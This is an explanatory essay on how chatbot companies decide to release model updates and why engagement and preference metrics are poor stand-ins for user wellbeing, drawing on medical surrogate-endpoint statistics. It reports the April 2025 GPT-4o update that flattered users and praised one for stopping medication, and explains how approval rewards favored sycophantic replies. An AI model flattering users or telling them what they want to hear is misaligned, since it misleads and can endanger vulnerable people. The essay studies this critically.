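# When favorable short-term metrics should not license deploying an updated AI model

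## What a release decision measures and what it leaves out

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to write replies by training on a vast amount of text. The company behind it replaces or retrains the model several times a year. Each new version answers a little differently from the last, and the company has to decide whether it is an improvement before releasing it to everyone. The company can find out within days whether people like the new version and come back to it, but it takes much longer to learn whether the version is good for them, because damage to a friendship or a skill builds up slowly and mostly away from the screen.

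Medicine has faced a similar problem for decades. Researchers who want to know whether a drug prevents death often measure something that shows up sooner, such as a change in the blood, and some of these early measurements have proved far more reliable than others.

### From training to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model that can already write fluently and train it to copy good answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each affects the resulting model. Small changes to this process produce different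 candidate models. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that for one update in 2025, engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety.

Such scores come from offline tests, which involve no live users. Some cover mathematics, coding or personality; others check for dangerous replies, and a bad result can block the release. Experienced staff also talk to each candidate, in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks", to catch faults that the scored tests miss. The company then runs an A/B test before deciding whether to release the candidate. It gives the candidate to a randomly chosen group of users and compares them with users of the old version.

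*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes Meta's form of this cycle for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each A/B test ran for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the old one. Seven of the eight models that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement. Meta had also trained these models for engagement, using logs of user behavior and annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were. A good test result therefore confirms that the training raised engagement as intended, but it is much weaker evidence about anything the training left out.

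Slingshot AI updates its mental-health chatbot, Ash, on a faster cycle. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. Up to three candidate prompts pass a clinical review and go to users for about 48 hours. The company then discards any prompt that did worse on offline tests of safety or of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It adopts the remaining prompt that most increased next-day return, or keeps the old one if none increased it.

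So once a prompt has cleared the gates, Ash uses the metric alone to decide whether to release it. OpenAI leaves more room for people to override the metrics. In April 2025, however, its managers gave good A/B test results more weight than their testers' doubts and released a GPT-4o update, which they withdrew within days.

### What the metrics record

Most metrics from an A/B test measure either preference (which replies users approve of) or engagement (how much people use the product).

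| Metric | What it records | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | One user's verdict on one reply | The moment of reading |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two replies a person prefers | The moment of reading |
| Continuation | Whether the user writes again after a reply | 10 minutes, at Meta |
| Next-day retention | Whether the user comes back the next day | One day |
| Engagement breadth | How regularly users are active during the test | 7 days, at Meta |
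| Engagement depth | How much the active users do | 7 days, at Meta |
| Weekly or monthly return | Whether the user is still coming back | A week or a month |

Nie and colleagues define breadth as the share of test periods in which a user was active, averaged over all users. They define depth as total use divided by the number of people who used the product at all. Meta reports each as a percentage change from the old model. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

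Depth can rise even if no one uses the product more. Suppose that under the old model five people send 20 messages a week and five send 4, an average of 12. If the new model drives away the five light users and changes nothing else, the average among the remaining users is 20, a 67% increase. The loss would show up as a fall in breadth, which is a good reason to read the two metrics together.

The same usage record can reflect opposite effects on users. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and acknowledges that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to things they find useful. They often do, but the retention figures include both someone who opens the chatbot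 every evening because it explains tax forms well and someone who opens it every evening instead of calling a friend.

Some A/B tests track users over longer windows. *SERM* (2026), on a model that ranks search results, reports a 0.0359% rise in 14-day retention. The result shows how small an effect a large test can detect, but retention over any period measures whether users return, not how they are doing.

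### What user wellbeing is, and how to measure it

User wellbeing here means how well a person's life goes over time in mood, relationships, thinking and control over their own choices. This division follows *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), which reviews research on each area and compares a chatbot's immediate benefits with the possible harms of long-term use.

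A chatbot saves people effort and speeds up their work, but skills they stop practising may weaken. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. People can also use a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation or for company, but one that always takes their side can leave them less willing to repair a quarrel. Seeking comfort from it at a bad moment may grow into dependence and make them less tolerant of friends who have needs of their own. A chatbot also gives people privacy to explore who they are, but they can come to trust their own judgment less if its guidance replaces reflection.

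In each case, the benefit appears during the conversation, when a thumbs-up can record it, while any harm appears later and elsewhere. Denton and colleagues identify possible risks but do not estimate how often they occur. They also report long-run benefits, including less chronic loneliness for some people who already have a moderate circle of friends. People also disagree about what makes a good life, so a company that overrules its users' preferences for their own good risks paternalism.

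Psychologists and doctors have standard questionnaires for parts of wellbeing. The WHO-5 has five questions on general wellbeing, such as how often a person has felt cheerful or rested. The UCLA Loneliness Scale measures how often people feel isolated or without companionship. The PHQ-9 covers nine symptoms of depression, and the GAD-7 covers seven symptoms of anxiety. None of the four measures critical thinking or control over one's own choices, so they leave half of the definition above unmeasured.

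Scores on mental health questionnaires change slowly, partly by design. The WHO-5, the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7 ask about the past two weeks, so a user who fills one in at the end of a 48-hour test is describing twelve days with the old version and two with the new. Asking only about today would not help much, because a chatbot affects loneliness or confidence mainly through repeated use. Individual scores also vary with sleep, work and family, so detecting a small average shift requires surveying many people more than once. Some of them stop answering, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. Zhu and colleagues cite survey burden and dropout as their reasons for choosing next-day retention over the PHQ-9, even for a mental health product.

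Companies have begun to test for some of these risks before release. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced test sets for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and for replies to users in mental distress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for an August update to ChatGPT's default models, describes a harder test in which simulated users steer long conversations toward problems. On self-harm, 90.1% of replies from the larger of the two new models complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the version it replaced. Experiments with real users showed no increase in bad replies, and OpenAI released the update while still investigating the discrepancy. These tests come closer to measuring wellbeing than a retention figure does, but they assess only the model's replies, and a user can develop an unhealthy habit through a series of acceptable replies.

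### Blood pressure and stroke

In medical terms, the target outcome is what a decision is meant to improve, such as survival or health for a drug, or user wellbeing for a chatbot update. A proxy is any measurement that stands in for another. A surrogate endpoint, or surrogate, is a proxy used in place of the target outcome to judge an intervention.

Blood pressure is a familiar surrogate. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) points out that patients feel no immediate effect from lowering it. Patients want to avoid heart attacks and strokes, but a trial that measures those outcomes needs many people and years of follow-up. Earlier trials of this kind found that lowering blood pressure reduces the risk of both, so the makers of a new blood-pressure drug had to show only that it lowered blood pressure.

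That permission rested on trials that measured both the surrogate and the target outcome. Ellenberg warns that a treatment can improve the surrogate but do harm by another route, and that a surrogate that works for one class of treatments may fail for a class that acts differently. Both objections apply to chatbot updates. An update that brings people back with more accurate answers works differently from one that brings them back with flattery, but both may produce the same retention figure.

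Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for using retention as a proxy: users of Ash who engaged more also improved more on the PHQ-9, and enough people have to return before anyone can measure a longer-run benefit. The second reason is fair for a young product. The first compares heavier users with lighter ones, and people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep using an app, so the comparison doesn't show whether a prompt that raises retention also improves recovery.

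### Four results of a decision

A company can release a candidate or withhold it, and the candidate may be better or worse for users than the version they have.

| | Update would leave users better off | Update would leave users worse off |
|---|---|---|
| **Company releases it** | Good release | Harmful release |
| **Company withholds it** | Needless hold | Justified hold |

Releasing an update too early and holding back a good one both harm people. Ellenberg makes this point about cancer and AIDS drugs: waiting for survival data may deny current patients a better drug, while acting on early data may give them one that does not help. The August 2026 update shows the harm that needlessly holding back a model can do. By OpenAI's measurements, the larger of the new models cut factual errors by roughly 60% on three sets of difficult questions, including one set covering medicine, law and finance.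 If OpenAI had held it back, people would have kept acting on wrong answers that the new model avoids.

A harmful release is easier to notice than a needless hold, because users may complain or reporters may find the people it hurt. When a company needlessly holds back a better version, users don't miss it because they never had it, and the company never learns whether the hold was justified. A tally of known failures will therefore understate the downsides of caution.

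Short-term metrics still have some value. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI observes, and a version that drives people away cannot do them much good. The question is when a company may release a new version solely because it passed its safety tests and scored better than the old one with real users, and when the company also needs evidence about wellbeing or people with the authority to block the release.

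A measured gain in retention may also be partly due to chance. Only two of Ash's eight test cycles gave a result that was statistically significant on its own at the usual 95% level. Multiplying the winning prompts' gains together gives 29.4%, but Zhu and colleagues reduced the figure to 13.2% because picking the best of several noisy results favors those inflated by chance. Better statistics can correct for this, but they cannot show that a real gain in retention benefits the user.

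### Where the comparison with drugs is weak

A model update is far easier to reverse than the effects of most drugs. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours. Easy reversal is a reason to require less evidence before release, but only for harms that someone notices quickly. Restoring the old model also does not undo what users did on the new model's advice.

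Frequent updates also make long-term effects harder to study. OpenAI made five major changes to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and updated ChatGPT's default model in May, June and August 2026. A three-month study of the June version would have outlasted its time as the default. Cancer trials have a milder form of this problem, because patients who relapse go on to other treatments, which makes survival harder to compare. Denton and colleagues note that it is already hard to trace a long-term effect to a particular model behavior. But frequent updates also make it easier to withhold a candidate, since the next one may be ready within weeks, whereas a further drug trial can take years.

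AI updates can also spread much faster than new drugs, which usually reach patients one at a time through doctors who can watch for trouble. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 1.2 billion, and a new default model can reach most of them in a day or two. An update that seriously harmed one in 10,000 of those users would harm 120,000 people. An A/B test with 100,000 people on the new version would include about ten such cases, too few to noticeably change any average.

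## A documented failure: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with an updated version that had done well in its A/B test. Four days later the company began withdrawing the update because it flattered users and endorsed almost anything they told it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published a longer post on May 2. In November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries added employees' accounts in a New York Times investigation, for which the paper interviewed more than 40 current and former staff.

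### How the update won its test

The first warnings came in March, in a series of emails from users to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders. The users had been having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or distress, so the company could not know how common such exchanges were.

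Engineers were meanwhile preparing the April update. Of the handful of candidates that reached an A/B test, one that staff came to call HH stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and daily and weekly return rates had by then become an important measure for him. He recalled that when OpenAI first hired a company to track usage in early 2023, some colleagues objected because they judged their work by what a model could do and saw no reason to care how many people used it.

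HH also had to pass the "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

OpenAI's own account describes a vaguer warning. The company wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style, and that some had said the model "felt" slightly off. Both accounts may be true, since a team can discuss a fault in a chat channel without recording it as a test finding. But in the employees' account, managers overruled people who had correctly identified the fault, while in OpenAI's they overruled people who sensed a problem but could not say what it was, which is much easier to forgive.

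The managers had to decide whether to hold back a candidate with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", as OpenAI put it. They released HH because, according to OpenAI, the users who had tried it responded positively. Lambert (2025), an AI researcher outside OpenAI, finds the choice understandable in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. Lambert estimates that a release team looks at something like hundreds of signals, nearly all of which favored HH. Researchers make their careers by improving measured scores, and models that feel slightly strange are common, so a tester can easily doubt an impression that no number supports.

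### Four days in April

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and Altman announced on X that the update had improved both intelligence and personality. Complaints began at once. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary of the public record by former government technologists, includes more serious examples. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

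OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to curb the worst of the behavior, and on Monday it started a full rollback. By Tuesday afternoon, Altman had posted that all free users were back on the earlier version and that paying users should follow later that day, according to Fortune.

OpenAI went back to GG, a version it had released in late March and described as having "more balanced responses". But during the rollback, Altman wrote that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG anyway because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Each version combined personality and abilities in a single model, so OpenAI could not return to an older personality without also giving up the newer abilities.

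OpenAI adjusted the system prompt for the version that stayed in service. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, concedes that a system prompt is easy to change but affects replies less than further training does. So a milder form of the same fault remained in ChatGPT's default model after HH was withdrawn. HH was so blatantly sycophantic that people posted its replies as jokes, which is probably why it lasted only days. Public complaints are a much less reliable way to detect a chatbot that agrees a little too often.

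### How user approval shaped both the model and the test

The update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings increased sycophancy further because users sometimes prefer the more agreeable reply.

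A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Someone describes a poor business plan, and the model can answer candidly or with flattery. The primary reward scores the candid reply higher, while a second reward, which predicts thumbs-up ratings, scores the flattering one higher. Training uses a weighted average of the two rewards.

| Reply | Primary reward | Predicted approval | Total with 15% weight on approval | Total with 30% weight on approval |
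|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.645 | 0.69 |

With 15% of the weight on approval, the candid reply scores well above the flattering one. With 30%, the flattering reply scores slightly higher, which is enough for reinforcement learning to favor it. If two teams each propose a change that shifts 15% of the weight to approval, each will find its own change harmless, and the fault will appear only when engineers combine them. The changes in HH were of different kinds and surely less neat, but OpenAI describes the same pattern.

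Lambert suggests why approval may have been especially easy to exploit. A standard reward model learns from a person's choice between two replies to the same prompt, whereas a thumbs rating concerns a single reply. A thumbs-down is easy to interpret, but Lambert has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up, and why. Lambert also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer. In ChatGPT, a user who shares a plan also rates the reply, and that user is the person most likely to enjoy hearing that the plan is brilliant.

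OpenAI was already relying on such signals before April. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes a method that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". In the passages that ziyunli reproduces, people involved in the training explain that ChatGPT shows users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and that OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal for GPT-4o. Early versions trained heavily this way did not do noticeably better on the company's internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked GPT-4o so much that engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

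LUPO used side-by-side choices, whereas OpenAI identified thumbs ratings as the new ingredient in HH. Both are preference metrics, which mix together how much people like a model and how capable it is. The finding about science and reasoning separates the two, because people clearly preferred the heavily trained versions even though those versions were not noticeably more capable.

OpenAI then used approval again to judge the finished model in its A/B test. As with Meta's engagement-trained characters, the model was likely to score well whether it won approval through better answers or flattery. An independent check would have had to measure something the training had not already rewarded.

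Outsiders disagree about whether OpenAI was deliberately trying to increase usage. Lambert reports that many respected people in the field believed it was, but he argues that the cause was a training and evaluation error, and that the people who train model behavior at the leading companies are not thinking about retention. The Times's reporting on Turley's yardsticks suggests that this does not describe the whole company, though both accounts could be right if they concern different people. Even if no engineer trains a model to bring users back, a manager who chooses among candidates partly by how many users return each day will, over many updates, tend to select for whatever brings them back.

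How much each ingredient contributed is still uncertain, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries more bluntly that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Georgetown Law cites Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that a system message also had unintended effects at launch. Engineers would have to retrain HH with one ingredient removed at a time to separate these causes, and OpenAI's post gives no such comparison.

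### The checks OpenAI had and the one it lacked

OpenAI listed its checks in the May post. They differed a good deal in how much power they had over a release.

| Check | What it covered | Power over the release | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behavior | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Informed the decision | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus replies about suicide and health | Could block | Passed |
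| Tests for false statements and deception | Whether the model invents facts or misleads | Mostly tracked progress | Not published |
| Hands-on expert testing | How the model feels in use | Managers could overrule it | Some testers uneasy |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage | Tipped the decision | Favorable |
| Test for sycophancy | Whether the model flatters or agrees too readily | Did not exist | None |

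The tests that could block a release mostly checked whether a model would help a user who wanted to do harm. Sycophancy harms users who mean no harm, and the safety tests included little that could detect it. OpenAI knew of the risk and had already written in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic. It also had researchers working on emotional reliance and on the way a model mirrors its user, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

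A sycophancy test alone might not have stopped HH. OpenAI already tested for false statements and deception, but used the results mostly to track progress. Managers might well have treated a bad sycophancy score in April 2025 the same way, as one more number to weigh against the model's popularity. Preventing the release would also have required a rule that a bad score, or a tester's objection, could outweigh the A/B test.

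### What OpenAI promised

In its May post, OpenAI described the release as "the wrong call" and wrote that its testers had picked up on a blind spot in the other measurements. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch. Where it could not measure these well, it committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when an A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight and consider a trial phase for volunteers. OpenAI had released HH without announcing it because staff expected a subtle change, and it now promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations.

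In its first statement, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned a slightly different fix, which was to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That could help with flattery that users enjoy at first but soon find irritating. But satisfaction is still a preference metric even when measured over the long term, and a user who has grown dependent on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it.

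### What became of the promise

By August 2025 OpenAI had a working measure of sycophancy. The GPT-5 system card says that OpenAI scored the model's replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. In a random sample of real replies from early A/B tests, OpenAI also found sycophancy 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users.

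The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do well on a score of this kind. A model can learn to avoid the phrases that a scoring system detects as flattery and still give in too easily in other ways. The second measurement, the sample of live replies, is better evidence because the prompts came from ordinary use. It also let OpenAI check what the replies were like, whereas the A/B test in April could record only that people liked HH's replies. But it still depends on how well the scoring detects subtler forms of sycophancy.

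OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company still had no release tests for emotional reliance, or for conversations with people showing signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, when it launched the August 15 version of its default model. When it later ran such tests on deliberately difficult conversations, only 50.7% of that version's replies met the policy on emotional reliance, and 27.3% met the one on mental health. An update on October 3 raised these figures to 97.6% and 92.6%.

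OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) made both subjects part of the standard safety tests for future releases. The reliance test distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing. More than 170 clinicians helped with the wider effort by writing ideal answers, rating replies or advising. When several of them judged whether the same reply was desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. That is decent agreement for a matter of judgment, but it leaves a fair amount of doubt about any single reply and about small differences between two models' scores.

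Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October Turley told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with people. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. In November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it designed to be more conversational. Fortune (2026) reports that the company took into account feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

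OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports lower scores on both new tests. The table below shows these scores alongside those for the October update and a later release. OpenAI revised the tests between releases, so only the two scores within a cell are comparable.

| Release | Compared with | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | August version | 50.7% to 97.6% | 27.3% to 92.6% |
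| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | October version | 98.6% to 94.5% | 94.4% to 88.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | 95.2% to 99.2% | 100% to 98.5% |

OpenAI called the November declines slight, but the share of test replies that broke the reliance policy almost quadrupled, from 1.4% to 5.5%, and the share that failed on mental health roughly doubled. The test conversations are close to a worst case, however, and GPT-5.1 Instant still did far better than the August version. Measurements during the A/B test suggested a small improvement on mental health and a small decline on emotional reliance, neither with much statistical confidence, because bad replies are very rare and the tests were relatively small. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate.

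OpenAI had to choose between releasing a more appealing chatbot and heeding a warning sign on a proxy for wellbeing, which is close to the situation its May promise covered. It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke that promise, because it had never specified how large a decline would block a launch, and the published scores have no pass mark. A company can run a test before every release and publish the result while managers still decide each time how much it matters.

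OpenAI also released later models despite declines on some safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced the long test conversations with simulated users. GPT-5.3 Instant did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance but worse on self-harm and sexual content. Online experiments showed no rise in bad replies about self-harm, and OpenAI released the model. In May 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant with statistically significant declines on two older safety tests. The share of replies within policy fell from 86.7% to 70.3% for gore and from 85.7% to 80.6% for sexual content. OpenAI also released the August 2026 update despite its lower score on self-harm. OpenAI had promised to treat behavior as seriously as its other safety risks, and these releases show that a decline in those other risks does not always block a launch either.

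OpenAI has since become more open about its updates. It released HH unannounced, but published a separate safety document for the August 2026 update, even though that update changed models within an existing version, GPT-5.6. But the documents for GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant give no score for sycophancy, the fault in HH. Willison complained that the GPT-5.1 document reveals almost nothing about what the tests contain beyond category names such as "emotional reliance". Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify its fixes.

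Commercial pressure to use preference signals continued. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the memo called for "better use of user signals" and for the top spot on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. "Better use" could mean more careful use, but the phrase alone does not show whether Altman meant that.

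OpenAI can make deployment depend on passing a test when it decides to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new tests of whether the model stays within the limits its operators set, which it must pass before OpenAI's own staff may use it widely. OpenAI introduced these tests after a security incident and because of the model's skill at hacking. The card also sets a rule against the model encouraging exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age, and reports better results on emotional reliance in tests for users under 18.

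The public record is biased because OpenAI writes safety documents for the models it releases. Outsiders can see when managers accepted a decline, but not when they rejected a candidate model on a tester's advice. The company may have kept its promise several times without outsiders knowing.

### What one case can establish

HH passed the safety tests OpenAI had at the time, and users preferred it to the alternatives, so a company that releases every update meeting those two conditions will sometimes release a bad one. Slingshot AI's procedure for Ash adds a condition by discarding any prompt that does worse on sycophancy. That might have caught HH if the test had been sensitive enough, but it would not catch faults that nobody has thought to test for.

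This case does not show how often a favorable A/B test hides a bad update. OpenAI's post does not give the A/B results and testers' verdicts for its other major GPT-4o updates. People know about HH because it failed in public. Nobody investigated the updates that tested well and did some good, or any whose harm went unnoticed.

The same gap makes it hard to judge the testers. They were right about HH, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how often they had disliked a candidate that turned out fine, and OpenAI's post-mortem does not show it. Suppose they had objected to six of the previous ten candidates and only one of those six was bad. A manager who always deferred to them would have held back five good updates to stop one bad one. If they had instead objected only to HH, the manager would have been foolish to ignore them.

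Lambert raises the possibility that HH was an improvement for most purposes: it may have been a better assistant in most conversations and useless mainly for personal reflection and debate. The users who complained were OpenAI's most vocal, so we can't tell from their anger what the average user thought. People in the A/B test had liked HH, and OpenAI's post gives no figures from the days after release that contradict this.

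No one knows how HH affected users' wellbeing either. OpenAI withdrew it on the basis of complaints, screenshots and its own monitoring of usage and feedback. The company was right not to wait for proof of injury, because replies that praise a decision to stop taking medication are plainly dangerous. The mental health crises that reporters later documented among ChatGPT users unfolded over weeks or months and several versions of the model, so they cannot show what four days of HH added. It would also have been hard to isolate the effect of those four days with questionnaires that cover two weeks.

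## Statistical theory: when a proxy can replace the outcome

A correlation between satisfaction and wellbeing across users does not mean that an update which raises satisfaction will also raise wellbeing. People who like a chatbot may well be better off than people who don't, and OpenAI's managers could have been right about that in April 2025 and still wrong to release HH. The biostatistician Thomas Fleming warned that "a correlate does not a surrogate make" in a talk summarized in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011).

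One of Fleming's examples is about pregnant women with HIV. Mothers with more CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are much less likely to pass the virus to their babies. Giving mothers the drug interleukin-2 late in pregnancy can raise their CD4 count, but it does not make transmission less likely because the count plays no part in causing transmission. The count still helps doctors identify mothers at high risk, just as low ratings may help a company find unhappy users.

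Fleming added that a measurement can mislead even when it lies on the path to the outcome. The outcome may have several causes, and the treatment may improve only the one being measured. For example, warmer replies could raise a chatbot's ratings without improving its advice, which may matter more for wellbeing. A treatment can also affect the outcome in a way that the measurement doesn't capture. A chatbot that persuades an isolated user to phone a friend could help that person a lot without earning an extra thumbs-up. And a treatment can do the kind of separate harm Ellenberg warned of. An update might earn higher ratings through better answers while also keeping people up later at night.

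### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice worked out what a surrogate must satisfy to avoid these failures. By his definition, a measurement is a surrogate if a valid test of whether a treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the target outcome. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) sets out this definition and its criteria.

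Let Z be the version of the chatbot a user received, S the surrogate, and T the target outcome. Then f(T) is the distribution of T among all users, and f(T | Z) is its distribution among users who received a given version.

- The treatment affects the target outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
- The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
- The surrogate predicts the target outcome: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
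- Among people with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the target outcome: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

The last criterion is the decisive one. If satisfaction is a surrogate for wellbeing, then among people who rated the chatbot four out of five, users of the new version must be doing as well as users of the old one, and the same must be true at every other rating. Satisfaction would fail this criterion if the update kept people up at night, because its users would be more tired than users of the old version who gave the same rating.

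When the criterion holds, the distribution of outcomes for each version is a sum over every level s of the surrogate:

f(T | Z) = Σ f(T | S = s) × f(S = s | Z)

Only the last term depends on the version, so an update can change wellbeing only by changing how many users are at each level of satisfaction.

Even so, when a surrogate has more than two levels, a treatment can change it without changing the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed data in which a treatment moves 200 of 500 patients out of the middle level, 100 to the lowest-risk level and 100 to the highest-risk level. The effects of these moves cancel out, so the treatment has no effect on the outcome. An update that divides opinion could likewise change a short-term metric without changing the outcome.

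### Why the decisive criterion is so hard to establish

Researchers can confirm the decisive criterion only by showing that a difference is absent, which takes far more data than showing that one exists. Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate the criteria with a trial of interferon-α in 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The target outcome was losing at least three lines on an eye chart within a year, and the candidate surrogate was losing at least two lines within six months. Interferon made patients' sight worse.

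| | Placebo | Interferon |
|---|---|---|
| Lost two lines at six months | 38 of 103 (37%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |
| Lost three lines at one year | 39 of 103 (38%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |
| Lost three lines at one year, among patients who had lost two at six months | 30 of 38 (79%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |
| Lost three lines at one year, among patients who had not | 9 of 65 (14%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |

The treatment clearly affected both measurements, and the early one strongly predicted the later one. The bottom two rows bear on the decisive criterion because they compare patients with the same six-month result. Among patients whose sight had held up until then, those on interferon were somewhat more likely to lose three lines by the end of the year. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.65 to 5. These figures are consistent both with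 a perfect surrogate and with a drug that did considerable later harm which the six-month test missed.

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed a looser standard in 1992. Researchers estimate the proportion of the treatment's effect on the outcome that the surrogate explains, and accept the surrogate if they are confident it exceeds, say, a half or three-quarters. Buyse and Molenberghs object that researchers can be this confident only when the treatment has an overwhelming effect on the outcome. Such effects are rare, and an update that affected wellbeing that much would hardly need a surrogate.

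A surrogate can fail the criterion even if the treatment's whole effect passes through it, because something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives a short algebraic example, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose an update makes everyone use a chatbot one more day a week, and each extra day adds one point to wellbeing. Each unit of a person's contentment also adds one day of use and, separately, one point of wellbeing.

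If two people both used the chatbot on five days, one with the old version and one with the new, the person with the new version would have used the old one on only four days. That person must therefore be less contented than the other, and has lower wellbeing despite equal use. If half the users have each version and contentment has a standard deviation of one unit, a line fitted to all users rises by 1.8 points of wellbeing for each extra day, nearly double the true benefit. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns of the same overestimate, and notes that short-term engagement might rise while long-term retention falls. Slingshot AI's comparison of heavier and lighter users of Ash may have the same flaw.

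### Evidence from many experiments

One experiment can settle little about whether a surrogate can replace the target outcome, so statisticians began to compare many experiments. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) ask for two kinds of evidence in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*. An individual-level association means that people with a better surrogate also have a better target outcome. A trial-level association means that interventions that improve the surrogate more also improve the target outcome more.

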